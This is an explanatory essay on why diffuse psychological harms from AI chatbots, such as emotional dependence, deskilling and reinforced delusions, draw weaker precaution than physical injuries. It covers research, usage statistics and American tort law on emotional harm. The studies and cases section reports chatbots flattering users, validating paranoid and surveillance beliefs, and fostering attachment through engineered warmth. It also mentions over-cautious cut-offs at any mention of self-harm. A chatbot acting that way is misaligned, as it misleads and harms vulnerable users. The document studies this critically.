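# Why diffuse psychological harms from AI get weaker precaution than physical harms

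## What diffuse psychological harm and precaution mean

People use AI chatbots for work, advice and company. Product safety rules developed around physical injuries such as burns, choking and electric shock, which a chatbot cannot directly cause. But a chatbot may leave a person more distressed, more isolated or less able to think through a question alone. So far, these harms have prompted weaker precautions than physical injuries have, and part of that difference may be justified.

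In a hypothetical case, two people use the same chatbot. The first talks with it about suicide for several months and then dies. The second uses it in the evenings because it answers faster than his friends. After half a year he has mostly stopped writing to them, and he asks the chatbot about small decisions he used to make alone. The Hemingway Report, a newsletter on mental health, describes someone much like the second man. Marcus has been talking with an AI companion for five months and does not think of himself as lonely.

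The first case leaves a death certificate, a chat log and a family with questions. Nobody opens a file on the second man, who has no diagnosis and has made no complaint. The company probably sees him as a satisfied customer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among the conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

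Companies can overlook even an acute crisis. In the newsletter's other example, a woman tells a chatbot that she sometimes thinks about hurting herself. It shows her a crisis line number, she closes the app without calling, and the company records the exchange as a success.

### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

The first user's injury is physical and the second's is mental, but that may not be the only reason institutions notice the first and overlook the second. The injuries also differ in how concentrated the harm is. The first is a concentrated harm, a large loss to one identifiable person at a known time. The second is part of a diffuse harm, which is spread thinly over many people, often slowly, so that it shows up in rates and seldom in identifiable cases. If chatbots made a million people slightly more withdrawn, a good survey might detect it, but hardly any of those people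 could show that they would otherwise have kept their friends.

The two features combine freely.

| | Concentrated | Diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Bodily** | A child chokes on a toy bear's loose eye | Air pollution raises the rate of heart and lung disease across a city |
| **Psychological** | A chatbot feeds one user's delusion until he enters a psychiatric ward | Chatbot use leaves many people a little more isolated and less sure of their own judgement |

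Harms in opposite corners of the table differ in both features, so comparing them cannot show which feature causes the weaker precaution. Comparing the toy bear with the psychiatric admission isolates the effect of a harm being psychological, and comparing the bear with air pollution isolates the effect of a harm being diffuse. Many governments limit air pollution, which suggests that diffuseness alone does not rule out precaution.

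Suicide doesn't fit well in the table. The death is physical, and institutions can count it like any other, but it comes about through effects on the person's mind. Strong reactions to chatbot-related suicides are therefore weak evidence of how institutions treat mental harm that causes no physical injury. Diffuse harms can also be severe. Air pollution kills people, even though it adds only a small risk for each person.

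### The terms

Psychological harm is damage to a person's mental health or functioning, from lasting distress to psychosis or suicidal crisis. Researchers disagree about whether distress must last to count. Osman (2025), in *Laws are introduced globally to reduce 'psychological harm' online*, criticises new online safety laws for naming psychological harm without defining it, and favours a definition by the psychologist Amanda Heath: "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing". This definition works like the legal treatment of a physical injury, where one establishes how the person functioned before, shows the change, and grades its severity by recovery time. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, use a much broader definition that includes passing frustration and sadness, because they think a threshold such as a diagnosis would not reflect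 what users experience. Under their definition almost any product does some psychological harm, so one has to decide how much risk of it is acceptable.

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's ability to form true beliefs and reason independently, such as a reinforced delusion or a lost skill. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) uses the term "cognitive deskilling" for the weakening of critical thinking in people who leave it to AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a clinical case in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

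A lost skill is not always a harm, though. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count deskilling as disempowering only when a person needed the lost skill to perceive the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. The man who now consults a chatbot about his friendships may well have lost such a skill. Sharma and colleagues also expect small instances of disempowerment to compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion.

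Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that displaces relationships or impairs daily life. Frequent use alone does not qualify. Bengio and colleagues use the term in a narrower, more clinical sense that includes intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. Newer taxonomies separate dependence from crisis. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media commentary, has one category for dependency, which includes withdrawal symptoms and social isolation, and another for self-harm, delusions and psychosis. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) lists a "loss of independence" in which the user's identity and life outside the relationship with the AI go unacknowledged.

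Precaution means acting to reduce a risk before anyone has proved its cause or size. Under *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)*, from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (2024), regulators may take this approach when the harm could be significant and they cannot resolve significant uncertainty about the extent of the risk within a reasonable time. Assessors may not invoke precaution simply because they have not looked at the existing evidence. According to the guide, precaution can also create risk, for instance by keeping a beneficial product off the market.

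An AI company can take precautions by using a release gate, a rule that stops a model's release or continued use until the model meets a stated safety condition. Monitoring means measuring a harm without any rule that the result must stop or change a release. For example, OpenAI has published the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose messages suggest heightened emotional attachment. Measuring that share is only monitoring, but it would become part of a gate if a rule held back the next model whenever the share went above a set level.

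### From harm to precaution

A harm normally goes through five steps to change what a company releases. People recognise it as a harm, measure it, and find evidence linking it to a cause. A court or statute then imposes liability or a duty, and the company makes a different release decision.

The toy bear is quick to assess under PRISM. An assessment usually starts when a regulator learns of a product that may break safety law, often from a report of an injury, a complaint or a news story. The assessor describes how the hazard leads to harm, in three steps or a few more, estimates severity and probability, and then considers whether the public would tolerate the risk. The cause is also easy to establish. *Risk and the Regulatory Challenges of Smart Consumer Products* (Jenkins and Ayton, 2025) uses the bear as its simple case because the child would not have choked if the eye had been properly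 fixed, and the manufacturer bears the main responsibility.

The withdrawn chatbot user's harm goes unrecognized because he reports nothing. Even if a regulator heard of him, the guide would be little help. Under the guide, assessors should note foreseeable psychological harm during the later evaluation, but they should not normally build harm scenarios around it. Most of its examples are psychological effects of physical events, such as the trauma of escaping a burning house.

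There is no standard measure of psychological harm. Osman counts 17 tools for assessing it in cyberbullying alone. Some miss the severe cases that need psychiatric treatment and others fail to exclude people who are faking, so nobody knows accurately how common the harm is. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that small losses of autonomy could add up across a whole society, and they say empirical methods to detect this are lacking.

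On causation, Jenkins and Ayton contrast the bear with a smart baby monitor that a hacker uses to talk to a child. The hacker, the default Wi-Fi password and the manufacturer's weak security all contributed, and it is unclear how to divide the blame. With chatbots, the user's earlier state of mind may also be a cause. Studies that Bengio and colleagues cite suggest that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier AI use, so if heavy use and poor mental health are linked, either could be causing the other. Forensic psychologists handle this problem in individual cases by asking how the person, given their earlier condition, would have fared without the event. Osman wants online safety law to use the same method.

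Difficulty establishing causation also makes it hard to assign liability. Bengio and colleagues note that AI harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A release gate also needs a threshold based on something measurable.

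The order of these steps is not fixed. A legislature can impose a duty without proof of harm in any individual case, and precaution means acting before causation is proven. Still, a harm that nobody has recognised or measured rarely leads to a rule, so a disadvantage in the early steps usually persists through the later ones.

### When weaker precaution is underweighting

An institution underweights a risk if it takes less precaution against that risk than against another with the same expected harm and uncertainty. Expected harm is the number of people exposed, times the probability that any one of them suffers the harm, times the severity of that harm.

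Suppose ten million people will use a chatbot that has two flaws. The first will lead to ten deaths, each taking away 40 years of healthy life, for a total of 400 years. The second will leave 10,000 users in 4% worse health than usual for one year, which also adds up to 400 years (10,000 × 0.04). If the evidence on both is equally firm, and the company blocks the release over the first flaw but only monitors the second, it gives the second too little weight.

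These numbers are made up, and the 4% is the difficult one because someone has to decide how a year of mild withdrawal compares with a death. Some people would deny that any amount of mild withdrawal is as bad as a death, so they would not accept that the two flaws are equal. The two harms also rarely have the same uncertainty. An estimate of deaths might run from 5 to 15, while it may be unclear whether chatbots increase or reduce withdrawal, because some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues review find that chatbots reduce loneliness. People can take different precautions against risks that differ in these ways without being biased.

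There are several other reasonable arguments for weaker precaution against psychological harm. Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, accept that it is real and can be severe, but doubt that preventing it is a good policy goal. It is hard to assess objectively, which invites fraud, and people can hardly predict it in others. Heath (2025), in *Commentary on 'psychological harm'*, thinks that susceptibility to psychological harm can be measured but that a metric of the harm itself may not be worth developing. Policy could then protect susceptible groups without measuring the harm. Precaution can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. A chatbot that ends the conversation at any mention of self-harm may avoid saying something dangerous, but it also cuts off someone who had chosen to talk to it rather than to no one.

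Jenkins and Ayton worry about the opposite error, that an undefined idea of psychological harm could lead regulators into excessive caution and performative measures. They cite a survey on ten internet-connected products in which psychological risks made up 0.49% of the answers when people described the biggest risk in their own words. In *Psychological harm*, a review of the research on such products, Osman (2025) also finds that users are more concerned with crime and privacy. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the surveyed products included smart pet feeders and door locks, which few people expect to affect their friendships, and because someone like Marcus would not report the harm in any case.

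Poor evidence excuses weaker precaution only where better evidence was out of reach. Bengio and colleagues point out that outside researchers have limited access to real conversations with chatbots, but the companies hold those conversations. A company that could study them and doesn't cannot cite a lack of findings to justify doing nothing. Under the British test, uncertainty that will not clear up soon is also one of the two conditions for precaution.

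### How far safety engineering should stretch

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York ask which harms a safety assessment should cover. System safety, the engineering discipline used in aviation and nuclear power, tries to reduce the risk of harm to an acceptable level, and has traditionally defined harm as physical harm to people, property and the environment. They see sensible reasons for this focus, since physical harm is easy to observe and politically uncontroversial, and older systems could cause little other harm. Engineers did consider some mental states, but mainly because these could lead to physical accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions.

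*Risk of What?* argues that psychological harm should count in its own right. It says AI systems can cause this harm directly through abusive output, manipulation that keeps people engaged, and burnout among clinicians who are left with only the hard cases when AI takes the easy ones. Social media regulation provides a precedent, as the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". Tools for assessing psychological risk have also improved over the past two decades.

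The paper excludes systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democracy, partly because testers cannot identify them from a model's outputs. These harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics and economics as much as on the product. Including them would also require the discipline to guard against nearly every bad outcome, which would leave it without a clear subject. Fearnley and colleagues quote a journalist who compares this to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers as well as prevent injuries. They would leave systemic harms to "ethical AI", a wider category that includes safe AI.

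This moves the boundary from bodily to psychological harm. But the practical reasons for stopping there are largely about diffuseness, and they apply to the withdrawn user almost as well as to democratic decline. His harm is slow, it depends on the rest of his life, and no single output reveals it. The paper is meant to cover harms like his, since it lists "cognitive atrophy" among those that assessors should look for. Its worked example is a bow-tie diagram, a standard engineering tool with an undesired event in the centre, causes and preventive controls on the left, and consequences and reactive controls on the right. The event is toxic output from a chatbot, with more adversarial testing as a preventive control and limits on the rate of use as a reactive one. The example does not cover the withdrawn user, because a gradual withdrawal from friends has no event to put in the centre.

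Two of the same authors later drew the older boundary differently. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) place severe psychological injury, such as trauma, inside the traditional idea of safety, and treat milder effects on mood and wellbeing as the new addition. On that account, a severe breakdown in one person was never wholly outside safety engineering. They take no position on whether the widening is progress. It pushes developers to state which harms they have considered, but it also risks leading people to treat everyday experience as illness and to trivialise severe cases.

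## What studies show about psychological harm and benefit from chatbots

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. It also estimates that each week about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

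The shares are small, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, the figure the technology newsletter Platformer used to convert the shares into numbers of people. Weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
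|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column assumes that the shares stayed the same, because the February update gave no new ones. The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign.

Rare symptoms are hard to count accurately. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and warns that its estimates may change substantially. Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and that the software catches 400 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 1,400 people, almost three times the true number, and about 1,000 of them would not have symptoms. It would also miss anyone who never mentions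 their symptoms to the chatbot.

Even a perfect count would only show how common these signs are among users. To find out how much of the distress ChatGPT causes, one would need the rate among similar people who don't use it. Platformer points out that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year, so any product this popular has many users in crisis. Some of them come because they are in crisis. Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*, cites an estimate that about 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users seek psychological support. (Thomas Insel is a psychiatrist who led the US National Institute of Mental Health until 2015.)

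OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal plans each week does not show whether ChatGPT causes or prevents such cases on balance. That depends on the rate among similar people who don't use it. If their rate were also 0.15%, ChatGPT would have no net effect. If it were 0.10%, ChatGPT would be causing a third of the cases among its users, or 400,000 people a week. If it were 0.20%, ChatGPT would be preventing cases.

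Figures from other companies don't fill this gap, and they use different units. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300. Slingshot, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash, flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations (4%) as high risk for suicide or self-harm, but people go to Ash for psychological help. OpenAI released a first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered it alongside a report that the company's parental alerts had failed.

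### Delusions and suicidal crisis

Psychiatrists have started to publish cases in which a chatbot played some part in a psychotic episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital because she had delusions of grandeur and was hearing voices. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia for a week, and had a mild fever at the hospital, so her doctors looked extensively for a physical cause.

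In other cases the illness clearly came before the heavy use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media carried coded messages for him when he entered treatment. Six weeks later he had improved little and had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI. His AI use may have been a symptom of the illness, an obstacle to recovery, or both. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

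"AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive label, not an established diagnosis. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that case reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. Case reports have no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and stayed well, or whether the patients described would have fallen ill anyway.

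*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible mechanism by which chatbots could cause psychological harm. It is named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The mechanism depends partly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

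In the proposed loop, a user mentions a suspicion, perhaps that colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot agrees, in the fluent, confident tone it uses for everything, and he takes this as independent confirmation. He returns with a stronger suspicion. The chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, which now contains more paranoia, so its next reply goes further too. If he also sees less of other people, he has fewer chances to hear that he is wrong. The loop doesn't require the chatbot to believe anything. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar mechanism, in which the model's sycophancy and false statements interact with the user's existing vulnerabilities.

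To test whether a chatbot and its user can increase each other's paranoia, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, talk to each other. One played a user with some degree of paranoia and the other played the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no human took part. The result shows that this loop can occur in text. Two of the researchers, who work in British mental health clinics, say they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

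Sharma and colleagues found part of the loop in real conversations. In one group of transcripts, Claude told users over 30 to 50 or more exchanges that technical glitches and coincidences proved they were under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, users most often sought Claude's validation and built on it, and the distortion usually escalated.

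Severe potential of this kind appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, because someone who acts on a false belief may never come back to mention it. But it isn't an estimate of harm caused by Claude, since a transcript can't show what the user would have believed without Claude.

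Simulations can also test how chatbots respond as a crisis develops. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases involving outcomes such as suicide, psychosis and anorexia, and ran them with four models. An AI judge rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely. The judge rated each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could easily miss a gradual build-up. The percentages also depend on which scenarios and models the researchers chose, and are weak evidence of how often real users come to harm.

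### Attachment and dependence

Researchers can run randomised trials on milder effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

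On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both results. The differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. Discussing personal topics lowered dependence by 0.06 points compared with choosing topics freely, but raised loneliness by 0.03 points on a four-point scale.

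In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who talked with ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Participants were not randomly assigned an amount of time but chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one to 28 minutes. The analysis adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result is not explained simply by lonelier people choosing to talk longer. But a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to use the chatbot.

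Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's behaviour. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. Adding the pattern made the model warmer and subtracting it made it colder, so they could control how warm the chatbot was. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

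In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Over the month, users of warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that level.

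Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants went on wanting to use a chatbot while enjoying it less and less, a pattern they compare with findings from addiction research. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. If a million people made the second change, about 90,000 more of them would show the pattern.

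Whether this pattern is harmful is less clear. Kirk and colleagues derived it from ratings of sadness and enjoyment, but emotional dependence also requires that the chatbot displace relationships or impair daily life. They also measured loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and found no detectable difference after a month with a warm chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely.

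But a few people could be seriously harmed without the average changing much. If one user in a hundred got worse by one standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. The participants were also a cross-section of British adults who talked for a few minutes a day while being monitored, whereas some users of companion apps are lonelier and talk for hours.

The two trials disagree about personal conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to emotional topics relied on the AI more, by 8.6 points out of 100, than people assigned to debate British policy. In Fang and colleagues' trial, personal topics were associated with less dependence than a free choice of topics. The different comparison groups may explain this, since people are unlikely to become attached to a chatbot by debating policy, while people with a free choice can talk about whatever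 they care about most. The disagreement makes "emotional conversation" a poor basis for a simple safety rule.

More severe dependence appears in users' own accounts. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They placed 176 posts in a category covering addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships. One person described an "addiction to ai for about a year" during a period of isolation. The posts are good evidence that such experiences exist, but they can't show how common they are, because both forums are devoted to problems with AI.

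### Beliefs, judgement and skills

The best experimental evidence of epistemic harm concerns advice about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared how often 11 leading models and people endorse what a user has done. The models did so 49% more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

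The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be either sycophantic or disapproving of their actions. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the other group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a written scenario, the effects were roughly one and a half to three times as large.

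Warning people may not help much. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but the sycophantic advice influenced them just as much. Participants also rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to return, so user ratings mislead companies that rely on them.

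The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies as agreement, so they compare the effects of approving replies with those of critical ones. Part of the difference may arise because critical replies made people more willing to apologise, rather than because sycophantic replies made them less willing. A chatbot that approves when a critical friend would have objected still leaves a person worse informed, but the experiments don't measure how much worse off users are than if they had asked nobody.

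In the transcripts Sharma and colleagues studied, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of such regretted actions appeared in 0.018% of all conversations.

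Longer use can also change what people believe about AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot moved people about 5 points out of 100 towards believing that AI systems are conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. Whether that is a harm depends partly on whether the belief is true, but people shifted because of the chatbot's manner, which is a poor reason to change one's mind about consciousness.

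There is less evidence on lost skills. The 6% fall in clinicians' unaided tumour detection, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is a before-and-after comparison, so on its own it can't rule out the effect of other changes over the same three months. It also concerns professionals using AI for one visual task, which takes a different skill from the one people practise when they ask a chatbot how to answer a friend. Sharma and colleagues looked at whether people's beliefs and actions went wrong in a particular conversation, so their data would not show whether a user who always gets good advice from a chatbot is losing the ability to manage without it.

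### Benefits

Many people have no therapist to go to, and those who use chatbots for support are mostly satisfied. Insel cites a RAND study in which 13.1% of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7% of those had found it somewhat or very helpful. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good. It is better evidence that people felt heard or calmer, which may itself be a benefit.

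In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a conversation with a warm chatbot left people's mood slightly better, by 2.5 points out of 100, than one with a cold chatbot, but this advantage shrank over the month. The clearest gain was among people who discussed politics with the AI for a month. Their emotional health at the end was slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, than that of people who had talked to it once. People who discussed their feelings showed no such gain. The researchers had not randomised people between the month-long and single-conversation studies, so this comparison is only suggestive. They suggest that emotional conversations with a general-purpose AI may take time away from something better, without doing direct harm.

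Users found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones. This suggests that a company could, as a precaution, reduce attachment by making a chatbot less warm, without making it less useful. Users would enjoy it slightly less, and their mood would be slightly lower.

Chatbots built for therapy, such as Ash and Therabot, should be considered separately from general-purpose ones. Insel calls the evidence that chatbots are effective for mental health "still thin", but finds the safety data on Ash reassuring. Slingshot tested Ash and ChatGPT 5.2 with indirect questions about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave harmful replies 6% of the time, compared with 42% for ChatGPT.

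Slingshot also checked how Ash handled real crises. Of the 800 conversations that Slingshot flagged as high risk, Ash's safety software had caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and judged 80 of them to be high risk. Ash had still responded appropriately in 77 of those 80. Insel reports the three failures as 3 in 800, or 0.38%, but that total includes conversations that the clinicians had decided were not high risk. Without those, the rate is 3 in 536, or about 0.6%, which is still low. These figures come from the company that sells Ash, and they measure whether its replies were appropriate, not whether its users got better.

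Insel says few data suggest that the standard safe reply, giving the user a crisis line number, works. In the one study of uptake he mentions, about a third of users said they would call, but nobody verified how many did. He thinks the number was far lower, and would prefer chatbots to connect people directly with a crisis service or help them book an appointment.

### Why incident records favour bodily harm

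Trials are slow, so people who track AI risks also collect reports of incidents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has developed a framework for classifying these reports and applied it to the AI Incident Database, a public collection. The framework distinguishes tangible harm, which is "observable, verifiable, and definitive", from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly or which has no material or physical effect. Injury, property damage and financial loss are tangible. In a guide for policymakers, CSET gives psychological harm as an example of harm that may not be directly observable.

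Tangible harm is easier to detect, and CSET concludes that data on it are more consistent and less noisy. The framework's requirements show why. A case of AI harm needs an AI system, an affected person or other entity, an actual or potential harmful event, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, anyone reading the reports could identify all four. In the case of the 13-year-old girl, readers might disagree about the link, given her fever and lack of sleep. If a man has gradually stopped writing to his friends, probably no one has reported it.

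In principle, CSET's framework can cover diffuse harm, because the affected entity may be a whole group, such as minors. But someone would first have to show, through a survey or a trial, that the group was worse off. A regulator who ranked AI risks by number of incidents would therefore underrate psychological harm, especially dependence, which, unlike suicide, leaves no death to report. Incident counts also don't show how many people each incident affects. CSET plans to add the severity and spread of harm to later versions of the framework.

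### How strong the evidence is for each kind of harm

For acute harm, there is good evidence that chatbots have reinforced delusions in particular conversations, but only weak evidence on how often this makes anyone ill. Case reports and transcripts can't establish a relative risk, which is the rate of illness among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users. Trials are unlikely to establish one either, because no ethics board would let researchers assign people with psychosis to a chatbot that confirms their delusions. Large studies that follow users and non-users over time could help, and the clinicians who reported the case of manic psychosis call for them. Until such studies are done, an institution that waits for experimental proof before acting will discount the most severe psychological harms more than the mild ones.

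The evidence on dependence is stronger in one respect, because Kirk and colleagues showed in a randomised trial that a design choice increases attachment. They did not find that the attachment damaged people's social lives or mental health within a month. A longer trial with heavier users could test for such damage, and would be easier to justify ethically than a trial on psychosis.

Epistemic harm has the clearest causal evidence, but only for a short-term effect on judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a chatbot can make people surer they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. They measured this straight after the conversation, and the effect may have worn off by the time participants next spoke to the other person.

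## How tort law restricts claims for emotional harm

A person might have no claim against a chatbot's company even with good evidence that the chatbot made them ill. People who sue over careless injury usually rely on the tort of negligence, which has four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused damage, and the damage is of a kind that the law compensates.

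In bodily injury cases, the duty of care is rarely in dispute. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg has to pay for both the injury and the nightmares that follow. If the car just misses and the pedestrian has only the nightmares, American courts usually require something more before they award damages. In *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Gottshall* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court described such claims as being for mental or emotional harm "not directly brought about by a physical injury", although the harm may later appear as physical symptoms. Nearly all states recognised these claims by then, but they had developed three main tests to limit them.

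### Three American tests

The physical impact test is the oldest and strictest limit on claims for emotional harm. The New York Court of Appeals applied it in *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway Co* in 1896. Five years earlier, Annie Mitchell was waiting to board a streetcar when another of the company's horse-drawn cars turned so close to her that she ended up standing between the horses' heads. She fainted from fright and later miscarried. Doctors testified that the shock was enough to cause the miscarriage. The court assumed that the driver had been careless and that she had not, but still ruled against her because she had suffered no "immediate personal injury".

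Mitchell's miscarriage was a bodily injury, but the court still rejected her claim. It reasoned that if fright alone gives no right to sue, the results of fright can't give one either, even if they include blindness or insanity. Her claim failed because the injury came about through her mind, which is also how a chatbot injures people.

Even slight contact could change the result. In *Jones v. Brooklyn Heights Railroad*, a falling lamp globe hit a woman on the temple, and she too miscarried. The court held that *Mitchell* did not apply because a jury could find that the blow had caused the shock.

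Under the zone-of-danger test, people can recover damages for emotional harm even if nothing touched them, as long as the defendant's carelessness put them at immediate risk of physical harm. Annie Mitchell would have met this test. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, 14 jurisdictions used it by 1994, and only a few still required a physical impact.

*Gottshall* shows what the zone-of-danger test leaves out. The case combined the claims of two employees of the railway Conrail. James Gottshall was replacing track on a very hot day when a friend on his crew collapsed. Gottshall tried for 40 minutes to resuscitate him but failed, and the supervisor then sent the crew back to work within sight of the covered body. Gottshall later spent three weeks in a psychiatric institution with major depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. The other employee, Alan Carlisle, had a nervous breakdown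 after Conrail made him work 12- to 15-hour shifts for weeks at a time. A jury awarded him $386,500.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled for both men. It thought judges could weed out false claims by checking whether the facts pointed to a "genuine and serious emotional injury". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed both judgments. Railway workers now had to meet the zone-of-danger test, as the Third Circuit explained in *Jerald E. Bloom v. Consolidated Rail Corporation* (1994).

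Carlisle's case is the closest of these to a chatbot user's slow decline. He and other dispatchers had often complained about stress, and medical experts testified that the job had at least partly caused his breakdown. But his claim did not rest on any moment when a train nearly hit him. A test based on near misses doesn't cover harm that accumulates over months, however severe it becomes.

The third test, for people who witness an injury to a relative, comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). A car had killed a child, Erin Dillon, as she crossed a road, and her mother and sister sued over the shock of seeing it. They had been a few yards apart, but the trial court dismissed the mother's claim because she was outside the zone of danger and let the sister's proceed because she might have been inside it. The California Supreme Court called the zone-of-danger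 rule hopelessly artificial and allowed the mother to sue because a careless driver should foresee a mother's shock.

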